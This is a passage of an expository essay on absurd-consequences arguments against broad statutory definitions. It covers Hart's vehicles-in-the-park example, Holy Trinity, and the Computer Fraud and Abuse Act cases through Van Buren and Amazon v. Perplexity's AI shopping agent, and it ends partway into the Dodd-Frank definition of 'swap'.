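# Absurd-consequences arguments against broad definitions in technology law, and how AI statutes answer them

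## How an absurd-consequences argument works

An absurd-consequences argument is an objection to a broadly worded law. The objector reads the wording as broadly as it allows, finds a case within it that nobody could want a law to cover, and concludes that the wording, or somebody's reading of it, must be wrong. Lawyers also call this a reductio, after the method of proof in logic. It is common in technology law, where legislators have to describe machines and practices that change faster than statutes do. Critics of the main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, warned that it could make it a crime to use a false name on a website. The federal definition of a "swap", a type of derivative contract, seems, read literally, to cover a bet on a football game. People have sued the owners of ordinary websites under wiretap statutes from the 1960s. When legislators began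 to define "artificial intelligence", opponents objected that a pocket calculator met the definition.

Some of these objections are sound and some are debating tricks. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Read broadly, the law's term covers case X.
2. Covering X would be absurd.
3. So the broad reading is wrong.

A defender of the law can deny the first premise, deny the second, or grant both and deny that the conclusion follows.

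A defender can deny the first premise by showing that X falls outside the law under the whole definition. Objectors often quote only half of a definition. The other half may require intent or a minimum amount of harm, or a later section may contain an exemption. The defender needs a limiting principle, meaning a rule in the text or its context that fixes where the broad term stops. A good limiting principle excludes the embarrassing example and also sorts the neighboring cases, so that a court or a company can predict the next answer.

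Denying the second premise means arguing that the law may sensibly cover X. Whether it can depends largely on what the law requires once X is covered. A definition of artificial intelligence that includes calculators does no harm in a statute that only orders a study, but it is a real problem in one that requires a license. Quoting a broad definition without the duties attached to it is therefore not enough to show an absurd result.

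The remaining reply is to accept both premises, that the text covers X and that covering X is foolish, but argue that the text is clear and so only the legislature can change it. This reply doesn't require defending the result, because it rests on a view about who has the power to change a law.

### A ban on vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave an example simple enough to test all three replies on. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids automobiles, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where logic cannot settle the answer and somebody has to choose based on the rule's purpose.

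If case X is the toy car, a defender of the park rule might find a definition elsewhere in the bylaws that limits "vehicle" to things that need a license plate, which would exclude the toy. The defender might instead argue that banning toy cars isn't absurd, since a heavy electric one can knock down a toddler. Or the defender might accept the absurd result and refer the parents to the town council.

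Hart showed that making the definition more exact can create its own problems. Suppose a judge defines a vehicle by three features of the standard case: it normally runs on land, can carry a person, and can propel itself. Applied mechanically, that test covers an electric toy car but not bicycles or airplanes. It is overinclusive because it covers cases outside the rule's purpose, and underinclusive because it misses cases that the purpose may well include. Both errors arise because the three features were never the reason for the rule.

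The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart with a harder case, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains why this is a stronger objection than the toy car. A truck is clearly a vehicle, so the case falls within the word's core meaning, yet keeping the memorial out seems silly. Fuller concluded that one can never tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

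The difference between the toy and the truck recurs in the case law. Levin, Segal and Stanford (2019) separate using absurdity to resolve an ambiguity from using it to nullify clear text. Almost every judge will do the first in some form, and the dispute is over the second.

### In court and in the legislature

The argument also works differently in court than in a legislature. In court, the words are already law and the judge must choose between readings of them, so an absurd result counts as evidence of what they mean. A legislature considering a bill has no enacted text to be faithful to, so an absurd case is a reason to redraft the bill. It is a much weaker reason to vote the bill down, since an amendment can usually remove the absurd case and leave the rest standing. The bill's sponsor also cannot answer that only the legislature can fix the text, because the legislature is already considering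 it and can amend it. Sponsors tend to say instead that no prosecutor would bring such a case, or that courts will read the words sensibly.

Both uses appear in the best-known American case on the subject, *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1892. An act of February 1885 made it unlawful to help a foreigner migrate to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". It was aimed at the practice of bringing in cheap unskilled workers under contract. In 1887 a New York church hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector. The government sued the church for the penalty and won in the lower court.

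The Senate committee that handled the bill had foreseen the problem. It reported that it would have preferred the words "manual labor" and "manual service", which would have met the objections of "a sharp and perhaps unfriendly criticism". But the session was ending, and an amendment might have killed the bill, so the committee kept the broad words and trusted courts to read them narrowly.

### The absurdity canon and its critics

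The U.S. Supreme Court read the act as the committee had hoped. It conceded that the act's wording covered hiring a rector, and that the list of exemptions weakened the church's case, because exempting actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants suggested that the act covered everybody else. The justices nonetheless held that a thing may be within the letter of a statute but outside its spirit. Among their reasons were the act's title, the committee's report, the country's religious character and the absurdity of the literal result. They also repeated some old examples. A law of Bologna that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets did not apply to a surgeon who opened a vein to treat a man in a fit, and an English law that made it a felony to break out of prison did not apply to a prisoner who fled a fire.

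Under the absurdity canon, courts should not read a statute in a way that produces an absurd result. In its strong form, the canon applies even where the words are clear. Manning's *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003) explains the canon's rationale and then argues against it. Legislators have limited foresight and time, so general language will sometimes produce results they did not anticipate. If a result offends values that nearly everyone shares, the canon's defenders infer that the legislature cannot have intended it. Manning objects that legislation comes out of bargaining, and the particular wording may have been needed to pass the statute for reasons no judge can recover. A court that narrows clear words to avoid an odd result may be undoing the compromise that got the statute passed.

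The force of this argument depends on the oddity. It is easy to believe that a strange exemption in a tax law was part of a legislative bargain, but harder to believe that anyone in Bologna insisted on punishing surgeons. *Rationalizing "Absurdity"* (Huang, 2024) proposes a narrower canon that would apply only where the text is ambiguous, and only against a reading whose foreseeable effects serve no legitimate government end. Justice Antonin Scalia, who led the textualist school, held that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of the enacted words and leave lawmakers' intentions alone, but he also kept a small version of the canon. According to *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation* (Krishnakumar, 2026), he and the lexicographer Bryan Garner would allow it only where no reasonable person could intend the result and the fault is an obvious technical slip that a court can easily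 correct. *Holy Trinity* fails that test because "of any kind" was not a slip. Most broad definitions in technology law also fail it because their drafters chose the wide words on purpose.

The modern U.S. Supreme Court's firmest statement of the opposing position is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex, and the Court had to decide whether that covers firing someone for being gay or transgender. The employers argued that almost nobody in 1964 expected such a result. The majority answered that an unexpected application of a broad rule reflects the rule's breadth and does not make it ambiguous. It also rejected a "canon of donut holes", under which a statute's silence about a specific case would create an exception to its general rule, and said that unwanted consequences are for Congress to fix. The majority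 accepted, however, that a word's ordinary meaning at the time of enactment may be narrower than its literal or present-day meaning.

*Bostock* is a weaker precedent against absurd-consequences arguments than it first appears, because the majority thought the result unexpected, not absurd. In practice, the justices argue from absurdity more loosely than the theory suggests. Krishnakumar studied 667 statutory cases that the Supreme Court decided between January 2006 and June 2022 and found that 52.8 percent contained at least one opinion citing practical consequences. Of the 505 opinions that cited them, 103 made an argument from absurd results, but only 20 of these used the word "absurd" or a variant. In the rest, the justices called results odd, strange, arbitrary or contrary to common sense. None invoked Scalia and Garner's limits. The justices also disagree about which results are absurd.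 In 41.7 percent of the cases with a divided vote, opposing opinions offered rival accounts of the consequences, as they did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the leading case on the computer crime law.

### Lenity, vagueness and major questions

Several other doctrines can limit a broad term even when no one argues that a result is absurd. Under the rule of lenity, courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Schauer thinks that Hart almost certainly took the park example from a case of this kind, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had arranged for a stolen airplane to be taken across state lines. A federal act made it a crime to transport a stolen "motor vehicle" in this way, and its definition of the term included a catch-all for any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. The Supreme Court held that the act did not cover airplanes,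 because people did not call them vehicles in everyday speech and deserve fair warning of what is a crime.

A court can strike down a criminal law as unconstitutionally vague, and so a denial of due process, if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it leaves the police to decide as they go. Critics often confuse vagueness with breadth, but a rule such as "No person shall bring any object with wheels into the park" is very broad and not vague. Neither lenity nor vagueness doctrine does much against a rule like that, and both do less in civil law than in criminal law, which matters for AI statutes that carry civil penalties.

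Judges also presume that Congress does not hide "elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make a fundamental change through a vague or minor provision. When the employers in *Bostock* invoked this presumption, the majority agreed that its holding was an elephant but rejected the argument because the ban on sex discrimination is a central provision written in starkly broad terms. The presumption therefore helps much more against a minor clause than against a statute's main definition.

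A related rule, the major questions doctrine, applies to claims of executive power. An agency that asserts authority over a matter of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In a 2023 concurrence that Huang discusses, Justice Amy Coney Barrett cited Manning's article and presented the doctrine as common sense about context. On that view it works much like an absurdity argument, because no sensible reader would find so large a power in so few words. The doctrine's standing is uncertain. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that a power to "regulate" importation in emergencies did not authorize the president's tariffs. According to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources v. Trump*, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while Justice Elena Kagan and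 two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary reading. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also changed what a drafter can leave unsaid. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress could write a loose term and expect the agency to settle its meaning. *Avoiding Absurdity* (Sunstein, 2002) described and welcomed a line of rulings that even let agencies depart from a statute's literal words to prevent patently unreasonable outcomes. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, and judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous term means. But the decision left express delegations standing. Where a statute empowers an agency to define a term or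 fill in details, a court checks that the agency stayed within the grant and reasoned properly, and otherwise respects its choice. A legislature that wants a regulator to narrow a broad definition now has good reason to put that power in the text.

### Why drafters write broadly, and what they add

Drafters avoid narrow definitions, despite the trouble broad ones cause, for two practical reasons. People rearrange their affairs to fall just outside a narrow rule, and new inventions fall outside it without anyone trying. *McBoyle* shows how soon the second can happen. The act dated from 1919 and included a catch-all, but twelve years later the Supreme Court held that it did not cover airplanes, which already existed when it was written.

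So drafters keep the broad term and limit it. They may use delegation, which gives an agency power to define, exempt, update or set standards. They may set a threshold below which the duties do not apply. In AI law the threshold is often the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Other laws base it on what a model can do or what harm it could cause. Or drafters may write a carve-out, an express exemption from a definition or a duty.

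In the park example, delegation would let the parks commissioner decide which machines count as vehicles. That works if the commissioner acts before the summer. A threshold might ban only vehicles over fifty kilograms. That is easy to check, but it would admit a fast electric scooter and shut out many mobility scooters used by disabled visitors. A carve-out for ambulances and toys solves those cases but invites the argument that counted against the church in *Holy Trinity*, that the rule covers anything missing from the list of exceptions.

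### Three questions to put to a broad law

The record can partly show whether an absurd-consequences argument deserved to be taken seriously, starting with whether anybody ever enforced the law in the absurd case. A possibility that no prosecutor or regulator pursues may still frighten people or threaten unpopular ones, but it counts for less than a court judgment. It also matters who can sue, because officials can decline a silly case, while a private plaintiff who stands to collect money has little reason to. Other relevant facts are how long it took to fix the definition and whether a court, an agency or the legislature did so. A fix also has a drawback if it excludes conduct the law should cover.

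*Holy Trinity* does badly on the first two counts. The government did sue over a clergyman, and Congress did not exempt ministers and members of recognized professions until 1891, six years after the act. The Supreme Court ruled for the church in 1892, but its reading exempted far more than clergy. The justices read the act as covering only manual work, so employers could import anyone for intellectual work. In *McBoyle* the narrow reading did more direct harm. Congress did not add aircraft to the statute until 1945, so for fourteen years a thief could fly a stolen airplane across a state line without violating it.

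## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act: is breaking a website's rules a crime?

Congress passed the first federal computer crime statute in 1984, after a series of well-publicized break-ins. Existing laws on theft and trespass fit hacking badly, since a hacker who copies a file never enters the building and leaves the owner's copy in place. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) followed in 1986. Its central offense, 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and by doing so obtains information.

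The Act does not define "without authorization". It defines "exceeds authorized access" as accessing a computer with authorization and using that access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The meaning of "so" was later central to a Supreme Court case.

At first the offense covered only certain financial information. Congress has since widened it to any information on a "protected computer", an expansion that SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) dates to 1996. The term includes any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication". The Supreme Court said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that this covers, at a minimum, every computer that connects to the internet.

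A basic violation is a misdemeanor. It becomes a felony in some cases, such as when the offender acts for private financial gain or to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong), and some offenders face up to ten years in prison. The Act also lets people and companies sue for damage or loss, typically after showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

### From a broken rule to a federal crime

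Nothing in this text mentions a website's terms of service. A prosecutor can still get from a breach of those terms to a conviction in a few steps:

1. A website runs on a server connected to the internet, so the server is a protected computer.
2. Anyone who loads a page accesses the server and obtains information from it.
3. The owner may decide who uses the server and on what conditions, and the terms of service state the conditions, such as a real name or a minimum age.
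4. A visitor who breaks a condition either has no authorization or has some and exceeds it.
5. A visitor who knows the condition and breaks it anyway does so intentionally.

The basic offense requires no theft, damage or fraud, so on this argument a person commits it by signing up under a pseudonym to a site that requires real names. The fourth step, which treats every promise to a website as a limit on authorization, is doubtful. If it holds, private companies decide what counts as a federal crime, through terms that few people read and that the companies can quickly change.

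### The MySpace prosecution

Lori Drew, who lived in Missouri, helped create a profile on the social network MySpace for an invented sixteen-year-old boy, to get close to Megan Meier, a thirteen-year-old neighbor who had fallen out with Drew's daughter. The "boy" flirted with Megan for some weeks and then turned on her, and she killed herself. Missouri prosecutors found no state crime to charge. In 2008 the U.S. attorney in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, charged Drew under the CFAA because MySpace's terms required members to register truthfully. The jury rejected the felony charge, which required proof that Drew had used the site to inflict emotional distress, but convicted her of misdemeanors for the unauthorized access alone.

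Judge George Wu threw out the convictions in *United States v. Drew* (2009). He accepted that a deliberate breach of a website's terms could amount to unauthorized access. But if every such breach were a crime, he reasoned, the statute would be unconstitutionally vague, because the website's owner would in effect define the offense. He imagined a lonely person who lies about age or height on a profile, and a parent who messages the neighbors to sell a daughter's Girl Scout cookies. Megan herself was a better example, because she had broken MySpace's terms by joining before the minimum age of fourteen.

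*Drew* shows how a far-fetched reading reaches a courtroom. Prosecutors used the statute's breadth to try to punish someone whose conduct had disgusted the public, though they had no interest in false names as such.

### Sudoku at the office

Employers' computer policies raise the same problem as terms of service. David Nosal left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, to start a rival business. He persuaded former colleagues to log in with their own credentials, download names and contact details from a confidential database, and send them to him. The colleagues had permission to open the database, but company policy forbade them to pass on its contents. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorized access.

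In *United States v. Nosal* (2012) the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the charge by 9 votes to 2. Judge Alex Kozinski's majority opinion listed everyday office activities that the government's reading would make criminal, including chatting online with friends, playing games, shopping and watching sports highlights. An employee could do a sudoku in the newspaper but would risk prosecution for doing one on a website. The same reading would have made criminals of all teenagers who used Google before March 2012, because Google's terms barred minors until then. The government said that it would not pursue trivial cases. The majority replied that people should not have to depend on a prosecutor's restraint, and cited *Drew* as a case in which prosecutors had not shown it.

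The dissenters said that the case had nothing to do with sudoku. Nosal was charged under a paragraph of the Act that requires an intent to defraud, and sudoku players have no such intent. The majority answered that "exceeds authorized access" also appears in section 1030(a)(2), which does not require that intent, and that the phrase must mean the same thing in both places. The absurd cases thus came from a provision that prosecutors had not used against Nosal. The majority's approach is fair, because a court's reading of a shared phrase in one paragraph applies to the others.

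By 2020 the Second, Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits had adopted a narrow reading, and the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh a broader one. In theory, reading the sports news at work against company policy could be a federal crime in Atlanta, in the Eleventh Circuit, but not in San Francisco, in the Ninth.

### A license plate for $5,000

The Supreme Court settled that disagreement in *Van Buren*, a case from Georgia. In *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, Mann called the case the Court's first serious look at the statute.

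Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, asked a man named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took the recording to the sheriff's office, and the FBI set up a sting. Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate that supposedly belonged to a woman from a strip club, so that Albo could be sure she was not an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search on his patrol-car computer with his own valid credentials. He had learned in training that department policy forbade any personal use of the database. A jury convicted him of a felony under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

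Both sides agreed that Van Buren was allowed to use the system and to retrieve license-plate records with it. They disagreed about whether he was "entitled so to obtain" this record. Van Buren argued that "so" refers to a manner of obtaining information already stated in the sentence, and that the only one stated is using a computer one is authorized to access. On that reading, a worker who is allowed to open Folder Y commits no offense by opening it for a bad reason, but does commit one by getting into Folder X, which is off limits to that worker.

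The government read "so" to mean "in those circumstances". Under that reading, an employee could lawfully take a file from Folder Y in the morning to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by taking the same file in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, objected that the sentence mentions no such circumstances, so the government had to take them from contracts, workplace policies or any other document.

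The government objected that Van Buren's reading made the word "so" superfluous. Barrett answered that, because of "so", only a right to get the information by computer counts. Without the word, a person who broke into an electronic personnel file could claim to be "entitled to obtain" the contents because the human resources office would have handed over a paper copy.

Barrett then compared the Act's two bans. The ban on access "without authorization" covers outside hackers, who have no permission to use the machine at all. The ban on exceeding authorized access covers inside hackers, who have permission to use the machine but enter a part of it that is closed to them. Both involve what Barrett called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," meaning that a person either can or cannot enter the system, or a given area within it. The government's theory treated the two bans differently, making a bad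 purpose matter when somebody took a file but not when somebody logged in, and the government could not explain why Congress would have wanted that.

The statute's history also helped Van Buren. The 1984 version expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorized "purposes", and Congress removed that wording in 1986.

### The consequences as icing

Barrett turned to the consequences only after all this. She wrote that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as an employee sending a personal email from work. Outside groups argued in briefs that it would also cover people who embellish a dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook, and researchers who test websites for discrimination. Barrett called the point "extra icing on a cake already frosted", borrowing a phrase from Justice Elena Kagan. Because the text was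 clear, she declined to rely on the rule of lenity.

*Van Buren* supports using absurd results to confirm a reading that the text already supports, so it gives little help to later defendants who have strong hypotheticals but a weak textual argument. The opinion may still understate how much the hypotheticals influenced the outcome. Four appeals courts had read the same definition, including the word "so", the other way, and it is hard to believe that the prospect of making it a crime to embellish a dating profile had no effect on the six justices in the majority until the last part of the opinion.

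Barrett also questioned the assurance that prosecutors would leave trivial cases alone. The Justice Department's 2014 charging policy stated only that prosecution "may not be warranted" if the defendant had only broken a website's terms. In an earlier case, the department had testified that it could prosecute such a breach even if the harm was minimal. The intent requirement offered no protection either, because someone who knowingly pays bills on a work computer acts intentionally.

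The government's theory would also have made criminal liability depend on how a rule was worded. The government conceded that the Act punished improper access to information, not its later misuse. A police department could express the same rule as "do not open the database for personal reasons" or as "do not use what you find there for personal reasons", but only the first wording would make an officer like Van Buren a criminal.

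### Justice Thomas's dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought the text plainly covered Van Buren. He argued that whether a person is entitled to something depends on the circumstances. A valet may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride, and an employee may pull the fire alarm in a fire but not to escape a meeting. In his view, Van Buren could look up license plates only for police work, which he was not doing, so he had no right to the record by computer or by any other means.

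Thomas also argued from absurd results. If having one legitimate reason to open a file makes it lawful to open it for any reason, then a scientist with access to atomic weapons blueprints does not exceed authorized access by taking them to help an unfriendly nation build a bomb. A credit-card company's employee can look up an ex-wife's purchases without violating the Act if the job sometimes involves checking accounts for fraud. Yet a worker whose employer bans everyone from the "games" folder commits a crime by playing solitaire. These examples are as good as the majority's, and the solitaire example shows that *Van Buren* did not rid the statute of trivial crimes.

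Thomas argued that the Act might not reach the majority's examples. He reasoned that a person who believes the boss tolerates some web browsing does not intentionally exceed authorized access, and that someone who reads scores stored on a distant server obtains nothing from the office computer. He added that judges should ask what the words meant when Congress enacted them, not how people used computers in 2021.

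He also argued that trivial federal crimes are common. It is an offense to take a grain of sand from the National Mall, to break a lamp in a government building, or to let a horse eat grass on federal land. The basic CFAA offense carries about the same penalty. If judges could rewrite laws that made them uncomfortable, much of the federal code would be open to revision, and Thomas thought only Congress could revise it.

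The argument rightly warns against treating every silly application as proof of a misreading, but it is a weaker defense of the government's reading of the CFAA. A rule about sand on the Mall is narrow, and a visitor can see what it forbids. The government's reading would have made it a crime to break the computer-use rules in any employer's handbook or any website's terms, and a prosecutor had already relied on that reading in *Drew*.

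### What can close a gate

In a footnote to *Van Buren*, Barrett left open whether the gate has to be technological, such as a password, or whether a contract or policy can close it too. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the technological test on the Court, explained in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that a violator must get past a closed gate. If a sentence in the terms of service can close the gate, much of the old problem returns. A site could write "people who use false names may not enter", and a visitor using a pseudonym would again be entering without authorization.

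The Ninth Circuit has produced most of the law on this question, in disputes between companies. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Mondaq summarizes it, the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. If the company continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, its access is unauthorized. A letter can therefore be enough to revoke permission, at least for areas that already require a password.

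Web scraping, the automatic copying of pages, raised the question of whether a letter from a website's owner could make access unauthorized even when anyone can open the pages. A small analytics company called hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional network, and sold employers predictions about which workers were likely to quit. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter in 2017 telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019, and the Supreme Court told the court to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), reasoning that a public page has no gate, so opening one is probably not access "without authorization". The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so it was a prediction about the merits, not a final judgment. Later that year, however, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement,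 and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

Under the Justice Department's May 2022 charging policy, federal prosecutors are not to bring an "exceeds authorized access" case unless computer code or configuration, and not merely a contract or workplace policy, separates the forbidden area from the permitted one. The policy lists several of the examples that had troubled the courts as unsuitable for prosecution, including embellishing a dating profile, using a pseudonym on a social network, and checking sports scores or paying bills at work. It also protects good-faith security research. However, prosecutors may treat a person as unauthorized once that person has received and understood a clear written notice revoking all access.

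This commitment is much firmer than the 2014 version, but a defendant cannot enforce it in court, and a later attorney general can withdraw it without asking Congress. It also does not bind private plaintiffs, and the companies that write terms of service are the most likely to sue over them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon brought such a suit in November 2025 against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. Amazon had already told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, tried to block them, and sent a cease-and-desist letter. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon's central accusation was that Perplexity committed computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, in breach of Amazon's terms.

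The facts of Amazon's case against Perplexity resemble those of *Power Ventures*, with a password-protected account, a willing user and a letter from the site's owner. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from Amazon's store, though she called the question close. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold within days. At the June argument, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old statute to AI agents, Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*.

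On August 4 the appeals court vacated the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the panel understood the technology. The browser runs on the user's own machine, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's.

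The panel therefore concluded that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. It reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the person who entered the store was the user, because the Assistant is a tool. This let the panel avoid the question *Van Buren* had left open, because if Perplexity had not accessed the computers, it did not matter whether a letter had withdrawn permission.

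The panel also supported its conclusion with an absurd-consequences argument. If Perplexity was trespassing, its customers could be criminally liable for helping it, and the panel thought it unlikely that Congress would have made criminals of people who shop with an assistant. Unlike the Supreme Court in *Van Buren*, the panel also relied on lenity. It reasoned that the same words govern criminal prosecutions and civil suits, so a doubt about them has to count against liability in both. Lenity is usually weak in civil law, but this reasoning gives it some force in civil suits under the Act.

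The distinction between user and company may not hold up well. Perplexity's servers decide where the Assistant clicks, and if the agent ran in Perplexity's own data center, its visits would presumably count as access by Perplexity. In comments attached to McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman warned that a software provider that does too much for its users will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the responsible party. Goldman also asked where the ruling leaves users, since the panel noted that Amazon could still regulate their access through its terms of service. The panel limited its holding to the meaning of "access" and to this tool on this site.

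On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The suit went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice telling shoppers that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use. Similarly, LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ ended with the website's rules enforceable as a contract.

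### Who narrowed the law, and who got away

Prosecutors did bring the absurd case, charging someone with a crime for breaking a website's rules, but only once in so stark a form, and the conviction was thrown out. Private plaintiffs kept arguing for the broad reading in suits against departing employees and rival companies, who could owe damages even if no prosecutor was interested.

The narrowing took a long time because it was left to judges. Congress gave no agency the power to define "authorization" or to exempt harmless conduct, and it set no minimum harm for the basic crime. The $5,000 threshold limits civil suits but doesn't protect a defendant charged with a misdemeanor. Aaron's Law, a bill introduced in 2013, would have excluded terms-of-service violations from the Act, but it never passed. *Van Buren* came 35 years after the 1986 text and 20 years after an appeals court first adopted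 the broad reading.

Under the narrow reading, the Act does not protect people when insiders misuse information they are allowed to open. Before *Van Buren*, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of Roberto Rodriguez, a Social Security employee who used the agency's records to look up women he was interested in. Punishing Rodriguez or Van Buren would not be absurd, but the Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's hacking conviction, and the appeals court had already vacated his separate conviction for fraud.

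Other laws cover some of this conduct. In 2013 a jury convicted Nosal of stealing trade secrets, and also of CFAA offenses, because his associates had later used a current employee's password to get in. Another paragraph of the CFAA punishes deliberate damage to a computer, which can reach an employee who wipes files before quitting. A 1994 federal statute on drivers' records lets people sue anyone who knowingly obtains their motor vehicle data for an improper purpose, and it suits license-plate snooping better than a hacking law does. Other rules protect patient files and some government records. The clerk in one of Thomas's examples, who uses a rental company's location data to stalk an ex-girlfriend, may face only a state stalking charge.

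A legislature could have made Van Buren's conduct a crime without also criminalizing embellishing a dating profile, for instance by banning the sale of information from police databases. The Supreme Court had to choose between two readings of the Act, and each gave the wrong result in some cases. Employers can protect some data with technical limits, such as letting a bank teller open only the accounts of customers at the counter. That does not work for the police, because a patrol officer has to be able to look up any car on the road.

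## Swaps: is every sports bet a derivative?

When Congress rewrote derivatives law in 2010, it adopted a definition of "swap" at least as broad as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It never gave an agency the power to narrow that Act, but it told two federal agencies to refine the swap definition. This arrangement worked for more than a decade, until companies began to sell what looked like sports bets as federally regulated derivatives and the agency in charge sided with them.

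A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026). A swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange payments. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan may pay a bank a fixed sum every month while the bank pays the company the variable interest. The company gets a predictable cost, and the bank takes the risk that rates will rise. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults.

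In 2000, Congress left most swaps between large institutions unregulated. The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps on enormous amounts of mortgage debt, and the federal government had to rescue it in September 2008 when it could not meet demands for collateral. In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress brought swaps under the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on derivatives. Lawyers can easily redraft a contract to escape a narrow definition, so Congress wrote a broad one in six parts. One part names about twenty kinds of swap, including swaps based on weather and emissions. Another covers anything the trade later comes to call a swap.

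The part of the swap definition that later caused trouble is 7 U.S.C. 1a(47)(A)(ii). It covers any contract that provides for a payment "dependent on the occurrence, nonoccurrence, or the extent of the occurrence of an event ...".

Those words exactly fit a credit default swap, where the event is the borrower's default. They also fit a homeowner's insurance policy, which pays if the house burns down, and a contract that lets a household buy heating oil all winter at or below a set price, because the amount the dealer delivers depends on how cold the winter is. They even fit a ten-dollar bet on a football game, at least if the result could have an economic consequence for somebody.

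Contracts that count as swaps are heavily regulated. Section 2(e) of the act makes it unlawful for anyone except an "eligible contract participant" (broadly, a financial institution, a large company or a very rich individual) to enter into a swap outside a federally licensed exchange. Another section forbids states to regulate swaps as insurance. If nothing else limited the definition, it would be illegal to insure a house in the usual way, and state insurance regulators would lose their power over home insurance.

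### Two agencies and a list of exclusions

Dodd-Frank itself excludes some cases. One exclusion covers sales of goods for later delivery where both sides intend delivery, including the simplest fuel contracts. Congress left most of the rest to two agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds. The act directed them to "further define" the term "swap", and they published a joint rule in August 2012.

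The rule's test for insurance covers both the seller and the product. An insurance regulator must generally supervise the seller. The policyholder must have something to lose, must prove a loss, and can collect no more than the value of what was at risk. Nobody may trade the policy separately from the thing it insures. Familiar products such as life and health insurance qualify by name if a regulated insurer sells them. The test excludes a homeowner's policy from the definition of a swap, but not a contract that pays a stranger if the same house burns down, because the stranger had nothing to lose.

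The agencies listed types of ordinary contracts that they would not treat as swaps. The consumer contracts included agreements to buy heating fuel at a capped price, mortgages with a rate lock, and product warranties. The commercial ones included employment contracts, leases, and ordinary business loans. For contracts not on the list, the agencies gave factors to weigh, such as whether anyone trades the contract on a market and whether a business entered into it to speculate.

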